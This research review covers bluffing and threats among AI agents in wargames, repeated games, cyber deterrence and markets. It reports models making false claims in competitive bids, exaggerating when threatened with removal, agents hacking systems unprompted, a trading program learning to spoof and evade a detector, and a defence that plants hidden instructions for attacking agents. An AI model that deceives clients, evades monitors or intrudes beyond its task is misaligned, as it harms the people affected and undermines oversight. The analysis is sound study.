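The accidents in Payne's games raised an action by up to three steps and never lowered one. Critics say this rule built escalation into the results and that Payne then treated the outcome as the models' own behaviour. His main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to accidents, yet three of his footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. He also contrasts GPT-5.2 with Claude, which never went to all-out war.

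The critics are right about all-out war. Claude never chose it, but in nine of its 14 appearances it at least threatened cities, and an accident of two or three steps would have turned any such threat into an attack on them. If accidents had a 10% chance of happening and were equally likely to be one, two or three steps, each threat had about a one in 15 chance of leading to all-out war. Over nine threats, Claude had a 54% chance of avoiding it.

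The criticism is weaker for everything below that level. Accidents could happen only after a model had chosen a nuclear-level action, so they didn't start the nuclear phase of any crisis. The 46 accidents may still have done more damage than their number suggests, because a rival that mistook one for a deliberate act could respond in kind.

A rule that accidents can only escalate the conflict makes some sense, since the accidents that matter in a real crisis are mostly alarming ones. But orders to attack also get lost, and an officer may hold back a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did. A fairer rule would include some failures to act, and a second set of games without accidents would show how much of the escalation depended on them.

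### Knowing when the game ends

GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's scale was 900 in the games with deadlines and 175 in the others. Claude's stayed at about 850 in both. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) changes one thing at a time in a much simpler game. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a passive rival, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Any attack ends the game. In the basic version, the agents don't know how many periods there will be, and the program stops after ten.

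The other versions let the agents send public messages, added a third agent, or told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods. Four models each played every version 20 times, for 320 games in total. The rates below for each model are derived from Chupilkin's totals with and without that model.

| Games that ended in war | Basic version | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
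|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

The table supports both explanations. In the same basic game, one model never went to war and another almost always did. But when the peaceful model was also told the number of periods, it went to war in every game.

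In their private reasoning, the models explained that nobody can retaliate after the last period, so each side should attack then. If both sides expect that, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Three-quarters of the wars in games with a known end began in the first period. The deadline therefore mostly made war start earlier, unlike in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 sometimes held back until the last turns.

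Chupilkin's rules make a known end especially harsh, because one attack by either side finishes the game. Affonso's agents also knew when their ten-round games would end, but they could respond to a defection in the next round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. If two agents each independently held back 57% of the time, both would do so in only about a third of games, and Chupilkin's game would end in war in the other two-thirds.

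Adding a third agent raised the war rate partly because one more player could attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic version, the rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The rest of the rise came mainly from Sonnet, which never attacked when it faced one rival but sometimes did when it faced two.

### Does talk calm a crisis when it may be false?

Public messages cut the war rate in Chupilkin's game from 65% to 42.5%, even though agents could promise peace and then attack. Chupilkin attributes the drop to agents using the messages to build trust and propose rules. For example, some copies of GPT-5 promised never to attack without announcing it one period in advance.

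The timing of the wars doesn't fit this explanation well. An agent could read its rival's message only in the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, before anyone had read one. The content of the messages therefore can't have caused the drop. Agents in every version had to write a message, so the act of writing one doesn't explain it either. The most likely cause is that agents attacked less when they knew they would be able to talk.

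Reading the messages had almost no chance to help, because games that survived the first period nearly always stayed peaceful with or without messages. In the basic version, 29 games survived the first period and one of them later ended in war. With messages, 47 survived and one later ended in war.

Attacks by individual agents fell from 79 to 41, but attacks on a passive rival rose from 25 to 27, so the whole decline came from cases in which both sides attacked at once. An agent that relaxes because a channel exists is an easier target for one that doesn't, and a rival could exploit this with a false promise of peace. Chupilkin didn't measure how often the promises were true. The agents also had no hidden strength, so they could bluff only about their intentions.

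*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in four kinds of two-player game, each played for ten rounds. In half of the games, both agents sent and read one-sentence messages before acting in each round, so the messages could affect their choices. Messages cut how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, from 63.8% of the time to 18.9%.

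An agent that acts consistently is easier to predict, which should make its threats easier to judge. Here the agents settled on cooperation more often and earned more points, though consistency could also mean attacking every time. The average exaggerates the effect because two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched their action in almost every round when they couldn't talk and mostly stopped when they could exchange messages. For the other two models, switching fell by only 8 and 14 percentage points. Lorè and colleagues didn't check whether agents did what their messages said.

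### Whose threats were empty?

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, compared words with actions. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 180 of them against GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, they got 30 points each, and if both defected, they got 17 each. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so nobody knew when a game would end.

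Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. Promises to cooperate as long as the other side cooperated were kept in 94% to 98% of cases, but threats to punish a defection were carried out in only 50%. The paper presents this difference as a trait of the human participants, who keep their promises but bluff with their threats.

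The 50% pools both sides of the conversation, but the numbers in the paper's appendix suggest that it mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior. Anwar and Georgalos could test threats only in the version with a chat before every round. GPT-5.2 threatened punishment in 64.1% of those 849 chats (about 544), and people did so in 1.6% (about 14). The test covered the 108 threats that came after a defection. At most 14 of these came from people, so at least 94 were GPT-5.2's, and it followed through on between 43% and 57% of its own. Most of the kept promises were also GPT-5.2's.

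This fits Payne's finding that GPT-5.2 made many conditional threats and seldom acted on them. But some of the unkept threats in the prisoner's dilemma may not have been bluffs. The test compares what an agent said after its partner defected with what the agent did next. If GPT-5.2 offered a fresh start, warned that it would punish the next defection, and then cooperated, the study would count that as an empty threat even though GPT-5.2 had kept its word.

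The unkept threats did little visible harm. When GPT-5.2 couldn't talk, it punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. When it could, it often gave a warning instead, and people kept cooperating at a high rate. This is some evidence that empty threats can sustain cooperation between partners who both gain from it, but GPT-5.2 also promised to cooperate in 99% of those chats, so the threats may have added nothing. The game also carried no risk of disaster, and a player who called a bluff gained at most a few points.

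### Changing one thing at a time

Of the features that researchers have varied one at a time, a known endpoint had the largest effect. The choice of model had nearly as large an effect, with war rates in Chupilkin's basic game ranging from 0% to 95% across models. A third agent, a public channel and the identity of the country being advised each shifted results by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points, while sentences that added pressure shifted them by at most 8. This ranking is rough because the studies measured different things. Red's objective may have had the largest effect of all, since changing it made a crisis turn nuclear that models had twice settled, but the evidence comes from only a handful of games.

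None of these studies varied the objective and the menu of actions separately, tested a deadline in a nuclear crisis while keeping the story the same, or ran the same crisis with and without accidents. Two settings for each of these four features would make 16 versions of a game. At 20 runs each, that is 320 games, as many as Chupilkin played.

Such an experiment would test bluffing only if agents had hidden strength or resolve to lie about, and if the rival received each threat before acting. The researcher could then vary the share of false threats and measure how the number of fights changes.

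## Can a secret cyber capability deter?

Suppose the guard in the shipping company's network isn't bluffing this time. It knows of a flaw in the software on the intruder's ten servers and could use it to wipe them all. It could prove this by wiping one, but the intruder would then look for the flaw, repair the other nine and go back to the database. Describing the flaw would also let the intruder repair it. If the guard only says that it can wipe the servers, the intruder can't tell whether it's bluffing, because a guard without that ability could say the same thing.

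Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a cyber threat detailed enough to convince its target also reveals how to defeat it, while a vague one looks like "casual bluffing". They call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its targets could patch against it within weeks of its discovery.

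Some cyber threats still work after they are disclosed. Criminals who have locked a company's files can prove it, and the company may still pay if the ransom is lower than the cost of reinstalling everything. An attacker may also have planted something in hardware that the owner can't remove quickly. And a state known for its hackers may deter without naming any weapon. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained this kind of reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, though it wanted neither. A weaker state can then make equally vague threats and hope to be mistaken for a strong one.

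### What states show and what they hide

Governments had to choose whether to reveal or hide secret military capabilities long before cyber weapons existed. In the 1960s, the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them harder to find. A spy ring told Moscow anyway, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses this case to show why a capability that works only while it is secret is hard to use for deterrence.

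*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), a study of long peacetime rivalries, suggests that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to jam Soviet military command in the early 1980s, under the name Canopy Wing. Washington had good reason to hide it, because it had no substitute and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness cheaply. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. By this rule, a government should usually hide a software flaw that its rival can patch in a day, but it might reveal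 one in old industrial equipment that the rival can't easily update.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does while lying about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed and apparently fed it false technical details. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends showing that a missile can hit a ship at a given distance while keeping the data on its sensors secret.

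Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may not work when its owner needs it. The owner of an untested cyber weapon could therefore be bluffing without knowing it. Strong weapons can also go unnoticed. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships looked weak because they hid better weapons inside the hull.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen) identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: when it wants a substitute for military action, when it wants to make brinkmanship less risky, and when it is weak on the battlefield. Weakness often motivates bluffs too, so a sudden revelation isn't proof of strength. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken) points out that a rival may spend money on defences against a capability it only partly understands, so even a false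 revelation may be useful.

### When a nuclear threat becomes empty

Nuclear weapons are much easier to reveal than cyber weapons, because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about one side secretly hacking the other's nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, headquarters and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch.

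Suppose A and B are in a crisis over something worth 10 to A, and A would lose 100 if B retaliated with a nuclear strike. If B's retaliation is 95% likely to work, A expects to lose 95 in a war and backs down. Now suppose A has secretly sabotaged B's command system and cut that chance to 5%. A expects to lose only 5, so it stands firm. B still thinks the chance is 95%, so it expects A to back down and stands firm too. A can't tell B about the sabotage, because B would repair the system.

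B doesn't know that its threat to retaliate has become a bluff. Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had and could retreat from his threats over Berlin. A government that believes its deterrent works has less reason to retreat.

Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if the target notices something.

| | B's command system is intact | A has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| B notices nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because B is overconfident |
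| B detects an intrusion it can't repair | A can bluff | A can coerce B |
| B detects an intrusion and repairs it | B becomes more hostile | B becomes more hostile |

A can bluff when B's security software has raised a false alarm, perhaps one that A staged. B believes it has lost its deterrent and may give way, but it may instead launch its missiles while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay think the greatest danger comes when a strong cyber power faces a much weaker nuclear state, such as the United States against North Korea, because the stronger side is likely to get into the weaker side's systems without being noticed.

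Scholars have disagreed about whether doubts about nuclear command would make leaders strike early or hold back. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* tested this in wargames with 580 players. Fear of their own side's cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players who had a way into the enemy's command system trusted that access too much, which led them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. The results support the concern about overconfidence, but in the games the attacker was overconfident, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry mostly about an overconfident victim.

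### Decoys as bluffs

Decoy servers, or honeypots, are usually built to look vulnerable, but they also let a network's defender bluff. The defender can make an ordinary server look like a decoy, or claim to have decoys when it has none.

Suppose an attacker gains *V* by striking a real machine and loses *L* by striking a decoy, which raises the alarm and records the attacker's methods. If a share *d* of the machines are decoys and all machines look alike, a strike is worth (1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* on average. This is negative, and the attacker is deterred, when *d* is above *V*/(*V* + *L*). With *V* = 1 and *L* = 2, decoys must make up more than a third of the network. With *L* = 9, a little over 10% is enough. If striking a decoy does the attacker no harm, adding decoys will waste its time but never deter it.

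A defender with too few decoys to deter an attack can still protect some of its machines by sending a signal. Suppose a network has 20 decoys and 80 real machines, and the attacker gains *V* = 1 for each real machine it strikes and loses *L* = 2 for each decoy. If all the machines look alike, the attacker strikes, because it expects an average gain of 0.8 and loss of 0.4 per machine. But the defender could put the same faint signs of a decoy on all 20 decoys and on its 39 most valuable real machines. Striking all 59 would gain the attacker 39 and lose it 40, so it strikes only the 41 unmarked machines, and the bluff protects the other 39 real ones. If the defender marked 41 real machines instead, the attacker would gain 41 and lose 40 by striking the marked machines, so it would strike them too.

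This works only if the attacker can't tell marked machines apart. If it learned to recognise half of the decoys, the other ten could protect only 19 real machines.

Decoys are more effective against an intruder that has to move through many machines. If a fifth of the machines are decoys and the intruder has to pick ten at random, it has about an 11% chance of avoiding every decoy.

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested decoys on more than 130 professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their networks. The researchers put decoys on some of the test networks and warned some of the testers about deception. In their 2021 analysis, the effect was largest when there were decoys and the testers knew about them. A warning without decoys, a pure bluff, had less effect. This suggests that a defender with real decoys gains by announcing them, unlike an attacker with a secret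 flaw.

AI attackers can fall for decoys too. In 2024 Dario Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, a defence that lures language-model agents to fake services containing hidden instructions. The instructions could trap the agent in useless work or make it open its own machine to the defender. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time. With a tool like this, the shipping company's guard might have had a real counterstrike. But the agents Mantis defeated were far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may resist such instructions better.

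### What the newest models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted weak path for models to find, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

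*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

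The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters for deterrence, because an intruder loses much less by tripping an alarm if nobody responds.

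### Do better hackers make better bluffers?

In the first example, the guard's bluff worked if the intruder thought the threat was more than 25% likely to be real. So for every defender that can strike back, up to three others can make the same threat before it becomes worthwhile for an intruder to call it. If 2% of companies could wipe an intruder's servers, another 6% could bluff. If capable models raised that 2% to 20%, another 60% could bluff, so a threat that would have been absurd in 2025 may now be plausible enough to deter. Above 25%, every company could make the threat and no sensible intruder would call it.

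More groups can also make such claims. The AI Security Institute found that by early 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had narrowed their lag on cyber tasks from the 6 to 10 months it estimated in 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have been combining cheap open models with ready-made hacking software since September. The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, so they show that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but not that these groups could take over a network like Zero Energy. A victim who has heard about Astra may still believe they could.

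On the other hand, public tests reduce the reveal-or-conceal problem, because a model's skill at finding flaws keeps its value after a demonstration, unlike a particular flaw. The institute tested Astra on a network built for the purpose, so it could show what the model can do without exposing a flaw in anyone's real system. By Green and Long's rule, this kind of capability is safe to reveal. A company that receives a threat and can get a comparable model can also run it against its own network to see whether the model gets in.

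Tests can also show that some claims are unlikely. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. The model's success rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Someone who threatened to break into a target of that last difficulty with GPT-6 Astra would probably be bluffing. But results like these go out of date within months, and they don't cover models that a company or government keeps to itself. A test also can't show whether the sender of a threat has the model, or already has a way into a particular network.

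AI makes secret software flaws less durable. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than a thousand fixed in one month. A system's owner may by chance repair a flaw that an attacker has saved for a crisis, which turns a genuine threat into a bluff. This risk gives the attacker a reason to use the flaw early. An attacker with a good enough model can look for a replacement, so over time its threats may depend less on the flaws it has saved and more on how fast it can find new ones.

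Decoys are also less effective when attacks are cheap. Suppose a real machine is worth $20,000 to an attacker and striking a decoy wastes a $168 run. The defender would need about 119 decoys for every real machine to cancel the attacker's expected gain. If striking a decoy also exposed a secret flaw worth $100,000 to the attacker, one decoy for every five real machines would be enough.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

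Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter each other from a reckless race for the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by finishing first and lose 5 if a rival wrecked its project. It would stop only if it thought sabotage was more than two-thirds likely to succeed. If sabotage would only delay the project, even certain sabotage might not deter the state. A rival that claims to have access to the data centres can't prove it without losing that access, so its threat may be real or a bluff.

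If the state takes the threat of sabotage for a bluff and carries on, the rival must attempt the sabotage or back down. If the attempt fails, the rival may turn to missiles. It can prove much more easily that it has these, so they probably deter the state more than the secret cyber capability does, but using them could start a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They still regard cooperation and carefully designed deterrence as possible alternatives to racing.

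### Mistaking an intrusion for an attack

A cyber operation can escalate a conflict even when nobody has made a threat. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes three ways this could happen between nuclear powers. One side may mistake spying for an attack, malware may accidentally spread to nuclear systems, or one side may blame its opponent for something a third party did. The first mistake is easy to make because, as Gartzke and Lindsay note, intruders use many of the same methods to spy as to prepare a destructive attack.

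Bluffing could also provoke retaliation for an attack that never took place. To look strong, a group might claim that it caused an accidental power cut, and the victim may struggle to disprove the claim.

AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) described a system trained to look for digital weaknesses that hacked another company on its own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If such a model strayed into a rival's military network during a crisis, its owner would call it an accident, as would a government that had ordered the intrusion.

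Cyber operations have nevertheless rarely led to escalation so far. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyber operations against each other, mostly mild ones. Stuxnet did physical damage and a 2015 attack cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, but Gartzke and Lindsay see restraint in both. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

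This record is reassuring about the operations that governments have chosen to carry out. Valeriano and Maness counted about 110 incidents, none of which started a war. Even if the incidents were independent, that would be compatible with a risk of war of up to about 3% per incident. The sample is also skewed, because governments tend to avoid operations they expect to provoke a violent response. An agent that enters a foreign network on its own may not make that judgement.

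## What does bluffing do between competing agents in markets?

Threats in markets are mostly about price. An established seller, or incumbent, threatens to start a price war if a newcomer enters its market. But a price war would hurt the incumbent too. Once the newcomer has arrived, sharing the market is usually more profitable than fighting, so the threat is often a bluff.

### Selten's chain store

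In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. One town at a time, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. A competitor that stays out earns a payoff of 1 elsewhere.

| What happens in a town | Chain earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| It enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
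| It enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the 20th and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor, expecting this, enters. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't deter anyone in the 20th, so the chain shares the 19th too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain earns 2 in each town, or 40 in total. If it could deter the first 17 competitors and share only the last three towns, it would earn 91. Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but expected a real chain to fight early entrants and profit from it.

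### How a small doubt rescues the threat

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption by letting competitors think the chain might be tough. A tough chain would rather fight than share, perhaps because its costs are very low or its owner enjoys a fight. A weak chain has the payoffs in the table.

Suppose competitors think there is a 30% chance that the chain is tough. If only one town is left, a weak chain will share it, so entering is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. That is more than the 1 from staying out, so the competitor enters.

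With two towns left, a weak chain has a reason to fight in the first, because the next competitor may then take it for tough. But it can't fight every time, or competitors would learn nothing from a price war. Suppose 30 of 100 chains are tough. In equilibrium, 30 of the 70 weak ones would also fight. A chain that fights is then 50% likely to be tough, and at those odds the next competitor does equally well by entering or staying out. If it stays out two times in three, the weak chain gains 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average in the second town, exactly what it lost by fighting in the first.

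The first competitor therefore expects a price war with 60% probability. Entering is worth only 0.8, so it stays out, and the weak chain keeps the town without a fight. The competitor in the second town has learned nothing from this, so it still believes there is a 30% chance that the chain is tough, and it enters.

The bluff is stronger when more towns remain. With these payoffs, the minimum chance of toughness needed to keep a competitor out is 50% with one town left, 25% with two and 12.5% with three, and it halves again with each additional town. Even if competitors see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

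Whether this bluffing causes price wars depends on small differences in belief. The table below follows 100 chains that each face two competitors.

| Chance that a chain is tough | Weak chains | Competitors that enter, out of 200 | Price wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | always share | 170 | 30 |
| 30% | may fight to look tough | 100 | 30 |
| 20% | always share | 180 | 20 |
| 20% | may fight to look tough | about 173 | about 47 |

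At 30%, bluffing keeps out 70 competitors and starts no extra price wars. At 20%, the first competitor always enters, some weak chains fight to keep competitors out of the next town, and price wars more than double while hardly any competitors stay out. A weak chain that fights has carried out its threat, so in a narrow sense it wasn't bluffing, but it gives the false impression that it would gladly fight again.

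Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result by assuming a different doubt among competitors, who suspect that the incumbent may follow a simple fixed rule, such as "always fight". As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, the threat still deters some entry, but price wars become very rare. This version seems to suit sellers that use software, since a pricing program might well follow a rule like "undercut any newcomer by 5%", and an incumbent could falsely claim to use such a program. But a newcomer that could obtain the same program and test it would have no doubt left, and Selten's paradox would return.

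The argument requires several possible entrants. If there were only one, it could call the incumbent's bluff, because the incumbent would have no later entrants to frighten. Milgrom and Roberts point to ocean shipping, where government inquiries early in the twentieth century found many cases of established lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They also suggest that fierce price wars over coffee in the eastern United States may have kept Procter & Gamble's Folgers brand out of New York City. They admit it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines cut prices to scare off future entrants or just to beat the current one. Many economists at the time doubted that firms cut prices for either purpose, since price wars are expensive and a beaten rival can come back when prices rise.

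### When both sides pretend to be tough

A newcomer can also pretend that it will never leave. Kreps and Wilson study this case with one incumbent, one newcomer and many rounds, and find a price war that works like a game of chicken. Each side loses money every round and hopes the other will give up first.

With Selten's payoffs and ten rounds left, a weak chain loses 2 by fighting for one more round instead of sharing. It would gain about 30 if the newcomer then left for good, so fighting on is worthwhile if the chance of that is at least 7%. The newcomer loses 1 by staying for the round and would gain about 10 if the chain gave in, so staying is worthwhile if the chance of that is at least 10%. In equilibrium, each side gives up at about the rate that makes the other indifferent between continuing and giving up. The fight therefore has roughly an 84% chance of continuing for another round,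 even if both sides are weak and would have been better off sharing from the start.

An incumbent's bluff can keep newcomers out without a fight if only the incumbent has a reputation to protect and many towns are still to be contested. If both sides have reputations to protect, their bluffs prolong the fight.

### Building a warehouse or only announcing one

An incumbent can also make its threat genuine. Michael Spence in 1977 and Avinash Dixit in 1980 studied firms that build more capacity than they need before any rival appears. Suppose the chain spends 1.5 on a warehouse that is useful only for selling large volumes at low prices, which raises its earnings in a price war from 0 to 2.5. The chain can't recover the 1.5 whether it fights or shares, so it now prefers fighting (2.5) to sharing (2). A newcomer that sees the warehouse stays out, and the chain ends up with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 instead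 of 2.

Announcing a warehouse changes none of these payoffs, and neither does building capacity the owner can easily get rid of. An online seller that rents storage and computing power by the month can cancel both as soon as a newcomer arrives, so its spare capacity deters little more than an announcement would.

Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, show that an incumbent may also use a low price to signal, for example, that its costs are low. This signal is costly because the incumbent gives up money on every sale. But potential entrants know why the price is low, and they may enter less often, equally often or even more often than if they knew the incumbent's costs.

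### Bids full of false claims

In these models, firms bluff only when it is profitable. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they compete for customers. In each of the 50 scenarios in their "Bidding Arena", two agents bid for a job, each with a private profile of its real skills, costs and speed. In one, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements.

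Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When each agent made a single bid and the instructions did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of bids contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. When the instructions allowed deception, the range was 90% to 98%. In a longer version where bidders could question each other's statements, they made false claims in 80% to 92% of sessions even without permission to deceive.

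Ying and colleagues also let an agent review a session and rewrite its own strategy once. When the instructions did not mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of sessions with false claims rose for every model, to 90–98%. One model, Kimi, defended its misleading statements by writing, "I do not view this as malicious lying, but rather as 'bluffing'".

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet in the single-bid version their win rates sum to less than 20%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which makes the later rise in win rates hard to interpret. With one turn per session, the share of turns containing a false claim should also equal the share of sessions containing one, but the reported share of turns is lower, at 36% to 64% when deception went unmentioned. False claims were common by either measure,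 though perhaps less common than the headline figure.

GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and the auditor, which compared them with the private profiles. A weakness in GPT-4o could therefore affect both results. But two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions picked the same winner as GPT-4o in 96% of them, and mostly agreed with the auditor about which statements were false.

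However, misleading a client is different from deterring a rival. A deterrent bluff would be more like telling a rival, before it bids, "We will match any price you offer." Bidders in the arena could not withdraw, so nobody could scare them off. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the job, so lying carried no penalty.

Advice to be honest had mixed results. Some agents were told that being caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini won every contest in a smaller test and made false claims in fewer of its turns. But it made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models that revised their strategies without the advice.

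Pressure to survive also encourages exaggeration. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told models that a debate would have only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A score combining exaggeration, flattery, alarmism and attacks on rivals rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on open-ended research questions, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a definite answer. Adding a neutral judge that commented after each round lowered the score on open-ended questions from 1.15 to 0.55. These agents were debating, not trading, but the result suggests that models exaggerate most when nobody can check their claims.

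Penalties do not always stop such behaviour. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick memes to post in a simulated market. Models that had to earn enough to stay in the market chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often than models under little pressure. When agents competed with each other, they still chose harmful memes at a high rate even after moderators removed a post. The harmful memes weren't bluffs. They usually had the highest potential reward, so the agents may have judged the penalty worth risking.

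### Orders that the trader means to cancel

Spoofing is a form of bluffing in financial markets. A trader who owns shares places large orders to buy more at slightly below the current price. Others see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up. The trader then sells the shares and cancels the orders. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Unlike a deterrent bluff, which is meant to keep others out, spoofing is meant to draw them into trading.

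In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) found that a program can learn to spoof, or mislead other traders with orders it later cancels, without anyone suggesting it. He put a reinforcement-learning trader into a simulated market with about a thousand others, ten of which predicted prices from the list of waiting orders. Its reward was its profit minus a small penalty for each request to the exchange. A version that could not place and cancel waiting orders made about $400 a day. A version that could made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders, mostly at the expense of the ten traders that read the order list. On a detector trained on a scripted spoofer, this version scored 0.76 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.84 for a scripted spoofing strategy.

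The learning trader also had rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd suspects these occurred when other traders accepted its fake orders and it had to buy shares it didn't want. They would, in effect, have called its bluff, probably without knowing it was one. When Byrd used the detector to discourage spoofing, the losses disappeared, the score fell below 0.1 and the trader earned about a third as much.

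These profits depend on the ten traders continuing to trust a misleading order list. Real traders would probably learn to distrust it, and exchanges look for spoofing. In 2020 Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing model against a detector. The model learned to escape detection, but orders that have to look like honest trading can't exaggerate demand by much, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that escaping detection made the spoofing less effective.

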